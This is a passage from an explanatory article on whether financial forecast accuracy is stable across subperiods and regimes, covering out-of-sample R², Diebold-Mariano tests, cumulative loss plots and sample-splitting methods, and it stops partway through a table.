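# Testing whether forecast accuracy is stable across subperiods of financial data

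## How is forecast accuracy measured over time?

Financial forecasting uses existing data to predict quantities such as stock returns, exchange rates and price volatility. Researchers and investors usually judge a forecasting model by comparing its average error over a test sample with that of a benchmark, a simple forecast that a useful model should beat. The usual benchmark for stock returns is the mean of past returns, and for exchange rates it is the random walk, which predicts no change.

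A model's average accuracy can hide large changes over time. A model may beat its benchmark over forty years because it did very well in five of them, even though it did worse than the benchmark in most of the others. Anyone who adopted it in a bad decade would have done better with the benchmark. To test whether accuracy is stable, a researcher records the forecast and error for each date, divides the test sample into subperiods (blocks of consecutive dates), measures accuracy in each, and checks whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

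### The out-of-sample exercise

A model with enough free coefficients can fit almost any past data, so a good fit is weak evidence that it forecasts well. Forecasters therefore score out-of-sample forecasts, which use only data available before the outcome. In most studies, researchers make these forecasts after the fact, going through the historical data and ignoring at each date everything that came later. For this reason, *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2010) calls them "pseudo-out-of-sample".

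Suppose a researcher has monthly data from January 1980 to December 2019 and a model that predicts next month's stock return from this month's ratio of dividends to prices. The researcher fits the model on the years 1980 to 1999, the estimation window, and uses the December 1999 ratio to forecast the return for January 2000. The researcher then compares that forecast with the actual return and records the loss, the penalty for the error. Here the loss is the squared error, so a miss of three percentage points gives a loss nine times as large as a miss of one. The researcher then refits the model with January 2000 included, forecasts February, and repeats the process through December 2019. The 240 months from 2000 to 2019 are the evaluation sample.

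Refitting can follow either of two common schemes. An expanding window (Clark and McCracken call it "recursive") keeps its first date and grows by one month at each step. A rolling window keeps its length, so the oldest month drops out as a new one comes in. If the relation between dividends and returns never changes, the expanding window is better, because more data give steadier coefficients. If the relation does change, old data pull the coefficients towards a world that has gone, and a rolling window sheds them sooner at the price of noisier estimates. (A third scheme fits the model once and never updates it.)

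There is no firm rule for where the first window should end. Ending it later leaves more data for fitting but fewer forecasts to score. Clark and McCracken found that the ratio of scored forecasts to initial fitting observations in published work ranged from 0.05 to 10. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) is fairly typical, using a 400-observation rolling window and producing 487 forecasts.

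A forecast should use only data available when it is made, but it is easy to break this rule by accident. *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Welch and Goyal, 2007) tests a well-known predictor that combines consumption, wealth and income using estimated coefficients. With coefficients estimated from the full sample, the predictor had about 17% lower squared error than the historical mean. With coefficients re-estimated at each date from the data then available, its squared error was about 4% higher than the mean's.

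### The loss differential and the out-of-sample R²

The loss differential at a given date is the benchmark's loss minus the model's loss, so a positive value means the model did better on that date. The following example uses five months of invented returns and forecasts, in per cent. The benchmark is a long-run mean that rounds to 1 in every month.

| Month | Actual return | Benchmark forecast | Model forecast | Benchmark loss | Model loss | Loss differential | Running total |
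|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | +3 | +3 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | −5 | −2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | −3 | −5 |
| 4 | −4 | 1 | −1 | 25 | 9 | +16 | +11 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 25 | −9 | +2 |
| Total | | | | 50 | 48 | +2 | |

In month 4, for instance, the benchmark missed by 5 points and the model by 3, so the squared-error differential is 25 − 9 = 16. The mean differential over the five months is 2/5 = 0.4.

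The out-of-sample R² turns the same totals into a proportion:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of the benchmark's squared errors)

In the invented data, the R² is 1 − 48/50 = 0.04, or 4%. Campbell and Thompson (2008) use this form in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, with the historical average return as the benchmark. A positive value means that the model had a lower total squared error than the benchmark, and the value can also be negative. The model did worse than the benchmark in three of the five months, and its overall lead comes entirely from month 4. Without that month, the R² is 1 − 39/25, or −56%.

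R² also depends on the benchmark, so it is hard to interpret when the benchmark isn't named. Against a constant forecast of zero, the same five model forecasts have an R² of 1 − 48/55, or nearly 13%. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) reports R² against both benchmarks for US industry portfolios, and the values against the historical mean are generally lower there too.

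### Absolute and relative accuracy

Both measures so far are relative, meaning they show whether the model beat something else. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) distinguishes this from absolute accuracy, which is whether the model's own errors are small and unbiased, meaning zero on average. The invented model has a slight bias, with a mean error of 0.4 points, but its misses are large, typically about 3.1 points (the square root of its mean squared error). Neither figure shows whether the model beats the benchmark.

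Absolute and relative accuracy can change separately. In a market crash, the forecast losses of the model and the benchmark may both rise tenfold, which makes absolute accuracy much worse but leaves the ranking unchanged. Bias can also cancel across subperiods. In Rossi's inflation example, forecasts from the Federal Reserve and from a survey of professionals were too low between 1970 and 1980 and too high for the following two decades, so the errors offset each other when averaged over the whole span.

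A forecast can stay constant while its accuracy changes. Rossi gives the example of a forecaster who always predicts a country's average growth rate. The errors are near zero in normal times, positive in booms and negative in recessions. A volatile forecast can be more reliable than a constant one if the variable being forecast is volatile.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

A mean loss differential of 0.4 could easily be luck. The usual check is the test that Diebold and Mariano proposed in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I* (1991). It works with many kinds of loss, including ones that penalise errors in one direction more heavily, and it does not require normally distributed errors. The hypothesis under test is that the expected loss differential is zero. The statistic is the mean loss differential divided by its standard error:

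DM = (mean loss differential) / (σ / √P)

P is the number of forecasts and σ² is the long-run variance of the loss differential. If DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the researcher rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level. In the invented data, σ is about 8.7, so the standard error is 8.7/√5 = 3.9 and DM is 0.10. Five months are far too few for the test, but the example illustrates that a 4% R² can be far from statistically significant.

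The long-run variance is there because loss differentials at neighbouring dates are often related. Suppose each forecast covers the next three months. January's forecast covers February to April, and February's covers March to May. A surprise in March or April then hits both. As *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) notes, overlap of this kind creates serial correlation (correlation between a series and its own past) mechanically. The 240 forecasts then carry less information than 240 independent ones would, and the ordinary standard error is too small. The long-run variance corrects for this by adding the covariances between dates:

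σ² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)

where γ₀ is the ordinary variance and γⱼ is the covariance between loss differentials j dates apart.

Estimating that sum is the weak point of the test. For a forecast h steps ahead, the original method stops at γₕ₋₁ because the errors of an optimal forecast are uncorrelated beyond that lag. Actual forecasts are rarely optimal, and Shin and Schor (2026) list estimation error and misspecified models in *ForeComp* among the reasons correlation may last longer. The estimated variance can also be negative, which makes the statistic meaningless. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) found in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that this happens often with multi-step forecasts in samples of realistic length.

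A test's size is how often it rejects a true hypothesis, which should be 5% of the time for a 5% test. Its power is how often it rejects a false one. Underestimating the variance inflates the size, so the researcher finds differences in accuracy that do not exist. Shin and Schor compared a survey of professional forecasters with a no-change forecast over 40 quarters of US output growth. The original version of the test gave a statistic of 2.79, which clearly rejected equal accuracy. A version that allows for longer-lasting correlation and for uncertainty in the variance estimate gave 2.26, below the critical value of about 2.64, so it did not reject. They recommend trusting the more cautious versions when the two disagree in a short sample, as subperiods usually are, although these versions have somewhat less power.

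*Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) shows that the test loses power as the loss differential becomes more persistent (more strongly serially correlated), and that past a certain point it rejects true null hypotheses too often. Crude benchmarks tend to make persistent errors, so it can be harder to show that a good forecast beats a bad benchmark than that it beats a decent one.

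The standard test also assumes that the expected loss differential is the same at every date. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024) show in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* that the test can be unreliable when this assumption is false.

In studies of stock returns, the benchmark is often a special case of the model being tested. The historical mean, for example, is a regression on the dividend ratio with the ratio's coefficient set to zero. If the true coefficient were zero and the researcher knew it, the model and benchmark would make identical forecasts, every loss differential would be zero, and there would be no variance to divide by. Clark and McCracken explain that, in this case, the 1.96 threshold does not apply when testing whether the predictor has any value in principle. Welch and Goyal instead got their thresholds by simulating 10,000 histories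 in which returns were unpredictable. The ordinary test can still be used to check whether the forecasts as actually estimated, including errors in the coefficients, were equally accurate, but the theory then requires an estimation window of limited length, such as a rolling one.

### Why returns are a hard case

According to Welch and Goyal, the annual return on US stocks in excess of the short-term interest rate averaged 4.85% between 1872 and 2005, with a standard deviation of 17.79%. If the years are independent, the standard error of that average is 17.79/√134, or about 1.5 points, so even after 134 years the mean is uncertain by about three points either way. The predictable variation around the mean is smaller still. In the data of *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), the variance of returns is two orders of magnitude larger than the estimated signal. *Simple Portfolios that Deliver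 Consistent Decent Returns* (2026) also finds that statistical models fit past returns readily, but that there is very little persistent signal to fit.

A forecast with a small R² can still make money for an investor. Campbell and Thompson compare R² with the square of the Sharpe ratio, which is the average excess return divided by its standard deviation. For US stocks, the squared monthly ratio is about 1.2%. One of their better predictors, a smoothed ratio of earnings to prices, had a monthly out-of-sample R² of 0.43%. Dividing 0.43 by 1.2 implies that an investor using this predictor could raise average excess returns by about 36%, partly by taking more risk. Campbell and Thompson add that a large R² would imply implausibly high profits.

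An R² of 0.43%, however, is very hard to detect in a test of forecast accuracy. Suppose each month's return differs from its true mean by a predictable part, s, and noise, e. The benchmark forecasts the true mean, and the model also forecasts s without error. The benchmark's loss is (s + e)² and the model's is e², so the loss differential is s² + 2se. Its mean is the variance of s, and its standard deviation is roughly twice the standard deviation of s times that of e. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is about half the square root of R², or 0.033 when R² is 0.43%. The expected Diebold-Mariano statistic after P months is therefore 0.033 × √P, which reaches 1.96 only after close to 300 years. Even then, the test would have a power of only about one half.

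Over a single decade, the expected statistic is 0.36. Under a normal approximation, this perfect and perfectly stable forecaster has more than a one-in-three chance of doing worse than the benchmark in any given decade. Campbell and Thompson also concluded, in *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, an earlier version of their study, that a variable that truly predicts returns with a stable coefficient is quite likely to do badly out of sample for an extended period. A bad decade alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped working.

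Real forecasters must also estimate their coefficients, which adds error. Campbell and Thompson point out that if returns are unpredictable, the expected out-of-sample R² is below zero, because estimating a useless coefficient adds error that the historical mean avoids. An R² of exactly zero is therefore weak evidence in favour of a predictor, but no evidence that using it would have helped. The record on that more practical standard is poor. Welch, Goyal and Zafirov call predictive performance disappointing overall in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*.

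### The cumulative loss differential plot

A single R² or test statistic doesn't show when forecast accuracy changed. The simplest way to see this is to plot the running total of the loss differentials against the date, as Welch and Goyal did for each of their predictors. In the invented data, the running total is 3, −2, −5, 11 and then 2.

The slope of such a plot shows how the model's accuracy compares with the benchmark's. The model is beating the benchmark where the line rises, losing to it where the line falls, and level with it where the line is flat. The change in height between two dates, divided by the number of forecasts between them, is the mean loss differential for that subperiod. The height itself depends on where the evaluation began, so early gains can keep a line well above zero even if it has been falling for twenty years. To see the result for a later starting date, the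 reader redraws the zero line at the height the curve had reached just before that date. If the invented evaluation had begun in month 4, the zero line would move to −5 and the final total would be +7 instead of +2.

Welch and Goyal wanted to see a generally upward drift that stayed positive over the most recent decades and did not come from a single short or unusual episode. Their standard is sensible, but the line is easy to misread. Squared errors are larger in turbulent markets, so a few volatile months can produce the steepest parts of the line even if the model's proportional advantage never changed. A running total of pure noise also wanders away from zero, with long climbs and slides that look much like periods of good and bad forecasting.

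## How can a model be better on average and worse in some regimes?

A few volatile months can determine the average over a long test. We can see this by grouping the months into regimes, which are recurring market or economic conditions such as recessions or high volatility. A regime's months don't have to be consecutive, so the US recessions that began in 1990 and 2007 count as the same regime. If a model beats its benchmark in one regime and loses to it in another, its average accuracy depends partly on how many months of each regime the test contains.

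### Average accuracy as a weighted mean

Suppose a stock market has only two regimes, calm and crisis. In calm months the benchmark's mean squared error is 16 and the model's is 15.5. In crisis months the benchmark's is 100 and the model's is 103. Two researchers each test the model over ten years, one with 12 crisis months in the sample and the other with 24.

| | Benchmark's mean squared error | Model's mean squared error | Mean loss differential | Out-of-sample R² |
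|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm months | 16 | 15.5 | +0.5 | +3.1% |
| Crisis months | 100 | 103 | −3 | −3.0% |
| 108 calm, 12 crisis | 24.4 | 24.25 | +0.15 | +0.61% |
| 96 calm, 24 crisis | 32.8 | 33.0 | −0.20 | −0.61% |

The first researcher finds that the model beats the benchmark, and the second finds that it doesn't. The model is the same in both decades, and returns behave the same way within each regime. Only the regime mix (the share of the test that falls in each regime) differs.

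The mean loss differential over the whole test is a weighted mean of the differentials in the regimes, with the shares of months as weights. If w is the share of crisis months,

mean loss differential = (1 − w) × 0.5 + w × (−3) = 0.5 − 3.5w

This is zero when w is 1/7, or about 14%, so the model beats the benchmark on average only when w is smaller than that.

The mix of regimes does vary this much in practice. In *International Stock Return Predictability*, Siliverstovs (2015) tested forecasts from 1985 to 2010, which include three US recessions. By the official dates, recessions took up about 7% of months in both 1985–1994 and 1995–2004, and 25% in 2005–2010. If recessions were the crisis months of the example, the model's expected R² would be positive in both decades and negative in the last six years.

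The same arithmetic applies to volatility forecasts. Zhong (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Specialist Routing for Volatility Forecasting*, compared models that forecast the next day's variance for six exchange-traded funds from 2017 to 2025. The models included a GRU, a small neural network that processes sequences, and GARCH-t, a standard statistical model in which today's variance depends on recent shocks and recent variance. Zhong scored the forecasts with QLIKE, a loss that depends on the ratio of actual to forecast variance, and reported the median across the funds.

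| | All days | Low volatility | Middle | High volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.459 | 0.236 | 0.126 | 1.001 |
| GARCH-t | 0.569 | 0.946 | 0.457 | 0.288 |

The network has the lower loss overall, but in high volatility its loss is more than three times that of GARCH-t. Each model's overall loss is close to the simple average of its losses in the three regimes, which is consistent with each regime holding a third of the days. In that case, GARCH-t would have the lower overall loss if high-volatility days rose from a third of the sample to more than about 42%. The contrast between regimes may be overstated, because Zhong sorted days by realised volatility. If that includes the day being forecast, a model that habitually forecasts high will look good on high-volatility days for that reason alone.

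### Why volatile months count for more

Weighting regimes by their share of months gives the correct overall loss differential but not the correct overall R². In the first decade of the example, R² is 3.1% across 90% of the months and −3.0% across the other 10%. Weighting these by months would give an overall R² of 2.5%, four times the true figure.

Richling, Grieger and Rust (2025), in *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification*, give the correct weights. They study weather and climate forecasts, but the result holds for any score that has the form of the out-of-sample R². The overall R² is the sum, across regimes, of

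(share of months in the regime) × (benchmark's mean squared error in the regime ÷ benchmark's overall mean squared error) × (R² in the regime)

The product of the first two factors is the regime's share of the benchmark's total squared error. In the first decade, the 12 crisis months account for 1,200 of the benchmark's total of 2,928, or 41%. The overall R² is therefore 0.59 × 3.1% − 0.41 × 3.0%, which gives 0.61%. In the second decade, crisis months account for 61% of the squared error, although four in five months are calm.

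Squaring the errors produces this imbalance. A typical miss is 4 points in calm months and 10 in crisis months. The crisis miss is two and a half times as large, but its square is more than six times as large. If the loss were the absolute error, the crisis months of the first decade would supply only about 22% of the total loss.

Richling and colleagues use an invented 60-year record, split into two halves, to show that a large improvement in one half can change the overall R² only slightly. The benchmark's mean squared error is 0.26 in the first half and 2.70 in the second. The model's R² is 15% in the first half, 8% in the second, and 9% overall. Halving the model's squared error in the first half raises the R² there to 58%, but the overall R² rises only to 13%. Halving it in the second half instead raises the overall R² to 51%.

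Siliverstovs's results show this pattern in real stock returns. The model predicts next month's return in each of ten countries from this month's US return, and the benchmark is the historical mean. For Canada, the R² was 1.30% over the whole period, 12.87% in US recessions and −1.72% in expansions. These figures imply that recessions accounted for about 21% of the benchmark's squared error, although they made up only about 11% of the months. Weighting the recession and expansion R² values by their share of months would have given an overall R² of about zero. In five of the ten countries, the R² was positive overall but negative in expansions.

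These results are stronger evidence that the model improved forecasts in recessions than that it worsened them in expansions. In recessions, a test designed for models that contain their benchmark as a special case rejected equal accuracy at roughly the 5% level in nine countries. In expansions, it did so only for Sweden and Switzerland, and only at the 10% level. The small negative values in expansions are about what you would expect from estimating a coefficient that adds almost nothing to the forecast. But the recession figures are based on 34 months from three recessions, and more than half of those months are from the last one.

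A much larger study, *Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters State-Dependent Evaluation of Predictive Ability* (Siliverstovs and Wochner, 2020), found the same pattern in forecasts of 216 US economic series from 1985 to 2018, including output, prices, interest rates and share prices. The forecasting model condensed about a hundred series into five common factors, and the benchmark used only each series' own past. At a horizon of one year, the factor model had the lower error for 48% of the series overall, but for 69% in recessions and 25% in expansions. Its overall advantage was statistically significant for 43% of the series, about twice the share in expansions alone. Siliverstovs and Wochner conclude that a model can appear significantly better overall while being worse most of the time.

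A model can also do worse in turbulent periods. Baltas and Karyampas (2018), in *Forecasting the equity risk premium*, examined models that earlier work had found superior at forecasting stock returns in excess of the risk-free rate. These models produced significant relative losses during market downturns, when investors can least afford them. Market downturns and recessions don't cover the same months, so this result is compatible with what Siliverstovs found. But it means that when a model works can depend on how the researcher defines the regimes.

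Squared loss is appropriate for an investor whose losses are proportional to the squared forecast error, since crisis months should then dominate the average. But an investor who needs a forecast that is useful in most months can choose the wrong model by relying on an average that mainly reflects a few of them.

### Models tested over different periods

The regime mix can also reverse the ranking of two models. Call the example's model A, and suppose a second model, B, is slightly better in both regimes, with a mean squared error of 15.4 in calm months and 102 in crisis months. Suppose also that one researcher tests A on the decade with 12 crisis months, and another tests B on the decade with 24.

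| | Calm error | Crisis error | R², decade with 12 crisis months | R², decade with 24 crisis months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15.5 | 103 | +0.61% | −0.61% |
| Model B | 15.4 | 102 | +1.39% | +0.24% |

The reported figures are 0.61% for A and 0.24% for B, so A appears to be the better model, but B would have done better on either decade alone.

This kind of reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison gives one result in the pooled data and the opposite result once the data are split by another variable, here the regime. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) shows that the conclusion can flip again each time a further variable is added. The ranking of models found after splitting the months into calm and crisis may therefore reverse again if those months are split further, for example by the level of interest rates.

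A model can be less accurate than another in every regime but more accurate on average only if the two are tested on different mixes of regimes. When a researcher scores both on the same dates, each regime has the same weight in both averages, so a model that is more accurate in every regime is also more accurate overall. This reversal can occur when comparing published R² values from different periods, even if the benchmark is the same. If both studies report results by regime, a reader can recompute each model's average using a common mix, though this assumes that accuracy within each regime was the same in both periods.

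Pooling can also make a model look more skillful than it is. Hamill and Juras, in *Overestimating Forecast Skill Through Improper Application of Verification Metrics*, describe the problem for weather forecasts. Many scores are calculated as if an event were equally common in all the places and seasons in the sample, and when it isn't, the score can be falsely high. The same can happen with volatility forecasts. Suppose that volatility averages 10 in half of the months and 30 in the other half, with a variance of 25 around each average. A model that forecasts the right average for each month has a mean squared error of 25. A benchmark that always forecasts the overall mean of 20 has an error of 125, so the model's R² is 80%. That R² comes entirely from separating calm months from volatile ones, which is useful, but within either half the model is no better than that half's own average.

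### Errors of opposite sign

Squared errors can't cancel, because none of them is negative, but the errors themselves can. The previous section mentioned the inflation forecasts of the US Federal Reserve and of a survey of professional forecasters, which were too low in the 1970s and then too high for about two decades. Rossi put the forecasts for two quarters ahead through a standard check, which fits the regression

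forecast error = a + c × forecast + noise

If the forecasts are unbiased and their level does not help predict the coming error, a and c are both zero. Over the whole sample, the test statistic was 0.41 for the Federal Reserve (p = 0.81) and 0.44 for the survey (p = 0.80). These p-values are the chance of a statistic at least this large if a and c are both zero, so values this high give no sign of bias.

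Rossi then ran the same regression in rolling windows and took the largest statistic. The largest of many statistics tends to be high even when the forecasts are unbiased, so this test needs a higher threshold. For both sets of forecasts, the largest statistic exceeded that threshold at the 5% level. The full-sample test had missed the bias because errors in the early years offset those in the later years.

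The rolling result shows that the forecasts were biased at some point, but not how to correct the next forecast, since the direction of the bias had already changed once. Rossi also notes that oil prices, which nobody could forecast, pushed inflation up persistently in the 1970s, so some of the early misses may reflect bad luck more than poor judgement.

Errors can cancel across regimes as well as decades. *Latent-Regime Bias Auditing for Volatility Forecasting* (Chagas, Bento and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 models that forecast the volatility of two cryptocurrencies and five exchange-traded funds over the next five days. It sorted the test observations into calm, intermediate and stress regimes, using a grouping learned from earlier data. One neural network, PatchTST, had a mean error that rounded to zero at three decimal places. In the calm regime, however, its forecasts were too high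 by 0.014 on average (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.024). Average volatility in that regime was about 0.026, so the average excess was more than half the actual volatility. Since the calm regime held 209 of the 1,095 observations, the forecasts in the other two regimes must have been too low by a little over 0.003 on average.

PatchTST also had the largest squared error of the 16 models, so few people would have chosen it. But the model with the smallest squared error, another neural network, had the same problem to a lesser degree. Its forecasts were too low by 0.003 overall and by 0.006 in the intermediate regime. The test data cover less than a year, so a longer sample might give different figures.

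Loss differentials cancel in the same way as errors. If two models take turns at being better, the mean differential can be close to zero, and a Diebold-Mariano test will find no difference between them. (Rolling tests of relative accuracy, which a later section describes, exist to catch this.)

### Changes in the predictor and the market

So far the example has taken the errors in each regime as given. A simple model of returns can generate them. Suppose that

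return = β × x + e

where x is a predictor known in advance, β is its true coefficient and e is an unpredictable shock. Both x and e average zero and are unrelated to each other. The benchmark forecasts zero, and the model forecasts b × x, where b is the coefficient it learned from past data. The benchmark's error is βx + e and the model's is (β − b)x + e. If V is the variance of x, the expected loss differential is

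β²V − (β − b)²V = b(2β − b)V

The shocks don't affect the comparison because they add equally to both forecasts' errors. When b is positive, the model is more accurate as long as β is more than half of b. The relation between predictor and outcome can therefore weaken a good deal before the model becomes the less accurate forecast. If β drops below half of b, the model overreacts to x so much that ignoring x would be better.

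Now let b be 1. In calm months, β is also 1, V is 0.5 and the shock variance is 15.5, so the benchmark's mean squared error is 0.5 + 15.5 = 16 and the model's is 15.5. In crisis months, β falls to 0, V rises to 3 and the shock variance rises to 100, so the benchmark's error is 100 and the model's is 3 + 100 = 103, as in the table at the start of the section.

The model loses to the benchmark in the crisis because the relation has vanished, and it loses by as much as 3 because the predictor has become more volatile. If β had stayed at 1 and the shock variance had risen to 97, the benchmark's error would still have been 100, but the model's would have been 97. The more volatile predictor would then have helped the model, because an increase in V magnifies whatever advantage or disadvantage the model already has.

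### Why a changed coefficient and changed accuracy are different things

A break in the coefficients is neither necessary nor sufficient for forecast accuracy to be unstable, so a test for such breaks can't establish whether accuracy is stable. Rossi shows this with four examples, all of which use versions of the equation above. The numbers here are added for illustration.

In the first example, the coefficient changes and absolute accuracy doesn't. A forecaster always predicts zero, so the expected squared error is the shock variance plus β²V. At first β is 0 and the shock variance is 10, which gives an error of 10. Later β is 2, V is 1 and the shock variance is 6, which gives 4 + 6 = 10 again. The series has gone from unpredictable to fairly predictable, and the forecaster's accuracy is exactly what it was. (Someone who knew about x could now get the error down to 6, so stable accuracy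 can still mean a missed opportunity.)

Rossi's second example, which comes from earlier work with Raffaella Giacomini, does the same for relative accuracy. The benchmark forecasts zero, and the model estimates its coefficient from a rolling window. Let B be the average true coefficient in the window, with more weight on the dates when x was large, and let s be the variance of the estimate around B. Estimation error adds to the model's loss, so the expected loss differential for a given value of x becomes

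(2βB − B² − s) × x²

The model and the benchmark are equally accurate when this is zero, which happens when

β = B/2 + s/(2B)

For instance, if B is 1 and s is 0.2, the required β is 0.6. The benchmark ignores the predictor, which adds 0.6² = 0.36 to its expected squared error for each unit of x². The model's coefficient is too high by 0.4 on average, which adds 0.4² = 0.16 to its error, and estimation error adds another 0.2, so its total is also 0.36. As the window moves forward, B changes, and β has to change with it to keep the two errors equal. A real market would follow such a path for long only by a remarkable coincidence. The example proves that relative accuracy can be stable when coefficients are not, but it gives no reason to think that this happens often.

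In the third example, the reverse of the first, the coefficient is constant but absolute accuracy changes. This case is much easier to find in practice. The forecaster again predicts zero, β is always 1 and the shock variance is always 9. If V rises from 1 to 7, the expected squared error rises from 10 to 16. A change in the shock variance would have a similar effect. Financial volatility changes all the time, so we should expect absolute accuracy to be unstable even when the relation doesn't change.

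Rossi's last example has a constant coefficient and unstable relative accuracy. The model knows the true β, so its expected squared error is just the shock variance, σ². The benchmark is the mean of the last R returns. The expected loss differential is

β²V + (β² × average past V)/R + σ²/R

The first term is the error the benchmark adds by ignoring the predictor. The other two come from estimating the mean with only R observations, and they shrink as R grows. With β = 1, σ² = 16 and R = 240, increasing V from 0.5 to 3 raises the differential from about 0.6 to about 3.1. A test for a break in β would find no break, because β hasn't changed.

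In this last case the model's lead varies but never becomes negative, because the model uses the true β. Real forecasters have to estimate β, and then variance alone can change the sign of the lead. If β and B are both 0.5 in the formula from the second example, the bracket becomes 0.25 − s. In an ordinary window s might be 0.1, and the model wins. After a turbulent stretch, the shocks in the window are larger and the estimate is noisier. If s reaches 0.4, the model loses, although the true relation hasn't changed. Predictors of stock returns are especially vulnerable to this, because their coefficients are small compared with the noise in the estimates.

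Rossi lists other causes of unstable accuracy, such as fitting a straight line to a nonlinear relation. Another is data snooping, which means searching through many predictors until one appears to work by luck. The predictor's accuracy then fades because it never had any real predictive power.

Rossi advises testing the forecasts directly instead of testing the coefficients for breaks. She also reports an objection from Francis Diebold, who co-developed the Diebold-Mariano test and has urged more caution about forecast comparisons. If a researcher wants to know whether a particular coefficient changed, a test on the full data will often have more power than one on out-of-sample errors. That is a good reason to run a break test when trying to explain why a model failed. An investor deciding whether to rely on the model still needs to know about the forecast losses, and a break test would miss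 the change in them in the third and fourth examples.

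## How should the sample be divided, and how are the parts compared?

A researcher testing whether forecast losses changed must first decide which dates to compare. The division can follow the calendar, the state of the economy or patterns in the data, and this choice affects what the comparison means and which test is valid.

### Ways to divide the sample

The simplest method divides the evaluation sample into calendar blocks of equal length, such as decades. The researcher needs no theory of why accuracy changes and has little room to pick dates that suit a conclusion. The method works best when accuracy drifts slowly, because a block that mixes good and bad periods averages them together. In earlier work, Clark and McCracken scored forecasts for 1977–1989 and 1990–2003 separately. They note that this reveals changes in accuracy "at least using an ocular test", meaning by eye.

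A researcher can instead split the sample at an event with a known date, such as the collapse of a currency peg. This assumes that the event changed accuracy immediately and permanently. The researcher must choose the date without using the forecast errors. If they chose it because the cumulative plot changed direction there, the usual significance thresholds are too low (a later section covers this problem).

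Researchers can also divide the sample by recession dates, which for the United States usually come from a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. Fossati (2018), in *A Test for State-Dependent Predictive Ability based on a Markov-Switching Framework*, describes dates from an outside source as the most common basis for testing whether accuracy depends on the state of the economy. Researchers who pool recessions assume that the recessions are alike in the ways that matter for forecasting, but a banking crisis and a mild industrial slump may have little in common.

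Another option is a threshold on a state variable, which might put all months with GDP growth below 1% in one group. This assumes that accuracy changes at the threshold and that the threshold is in the right place. Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, show how much the placement can matter. They forecast US industrial production with and without data on new orders for durable goods, and used an index of financial conditions as the state variable. Zero on the index means average conditions, so it is the obvious threshold. In months above zero, the test statistic for a difference in accuracy was only 0.26. In months above 0.767, it was 2.17. (They found 0.767 by searching the same data, so it would be wrong to compare 2.17 with the usual 1.96.)

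When no observed variable identifies the states, the researcher can infer them with a Markov-switching model or clustering. In a Markov-switching model, the market is always in one of a few hidden states and moves between them with fixed probabilities. The researcher estimates the probability that each date belonged to each state. Clustering groups dates with similar features, such as volatility and trading volume, without modelling how one state follows another. With either method, the researcher doesn't have to set the dates by hand, but does have to assume that the number of states is right and that the states are related to forecast accuracy.

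Clustering is circular if the researcher groups dates by their loss differentials and then tests whether the groups' loss differentials differ. If 100 draws of noise from a normal distribution are split into positive and negative values, the difference between the group means will have a t-statistic of about 13. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) examines the same problem for groups of currencies. It compares a naive test, which treats the estimated groups as known, with a test that splits the sample and others that account for how the groups were chosen.

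### Real-time and after-the-fact labels

The NBER committee announced in December 2008 that a US recession had begun in December 2007. For the months in between, "recession" is an after-the-fact label, so an investor choosing a model in mid-2008 could not have looked it up. A real-time label uses only data available when the forecast was made.

Labels assigned after the fact are good enough for diagnosis. They can show whether a model beat its benchmark in recessions, regardless of when the committee announced the dates, and this may help explain why the model works. But they can't show that an investor could have gained by adopting the model at the start of each recession and dropping it at the end. Testing that claim requires labels that were available in real time.

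Some labels that seem to be available in real time depend on later data. Odendahl and colleagues classified months from 1966 to 2011 by GDP growth, using monthly estimates as they stood in January 2021. They describe their analysis as ex post, and report that other versions of the series gave the same results. Percentiles can cause the same problem. Whether a day in 2010 belongs to the most volatile third of a sample ending in 2025 depends on the fifteen years that followed. In Markov-switching models, "smoothed" probabilities use the whole sample. "Filtered" probabilities use data only up to the date in question, but the model's coefficients are often estimated on the whole sample.

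Publication delays also matter. In a real-time exercise on US output growth, Fossati took into account that a forecaster in late March 1987 would have had GDP figures only up to December and monthly indicators only up to January.

A label that depends on the outcome being forecast can mislead even as a diagnosis. Suppose a researcher labels every month with a return below −5% a "crash month". Any model that habitually forecasts lower returns than the benchmark will look good in those months, whether or not it has any skill. (A later section describes a study of stock returns in which future data leaked into the labels.)

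The researcher must also decide which date a label describes. Bauer and Kazak (2025), in *Conditional Method Confidence Set*, use the state at the forecast origin, the date on which the forecast was made. The alternative is the state at the date being forecast, which cannot be a real-time label. The two usually agree when horizons are short and states last a long time, but they differ at turning points, which are often the dates of most interest.

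### Comparing parts chosen in advance

When the researcher has fixed the parts before looking at the forecast errors, a simple regression can compare them. In the calm and crisis example, let C be 1 in crisis months and 0 in calm months, and fit

loss differential = a + b × C + noise

The estimate of a is the mean loss differential in calm months, and the estimate of b is the crisis mean minus the calm mean. If b is zero, the model's advantage over the benchmark is the same in both regimes. With more than two regimes, the researcher adds an indicator for each additional regime and tests whether the coefficients on all the indicators are zero.

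Suppose that the standard deviation of the monthly loss differential is 8 in calm months and 40 in crisis months, and that months are independent. Suppose also that the sample means happen to equal the true ones. The decade with 12 crisis months then gives these results:

| | Months | Mean loss differential | Standard error | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 108 | +0.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
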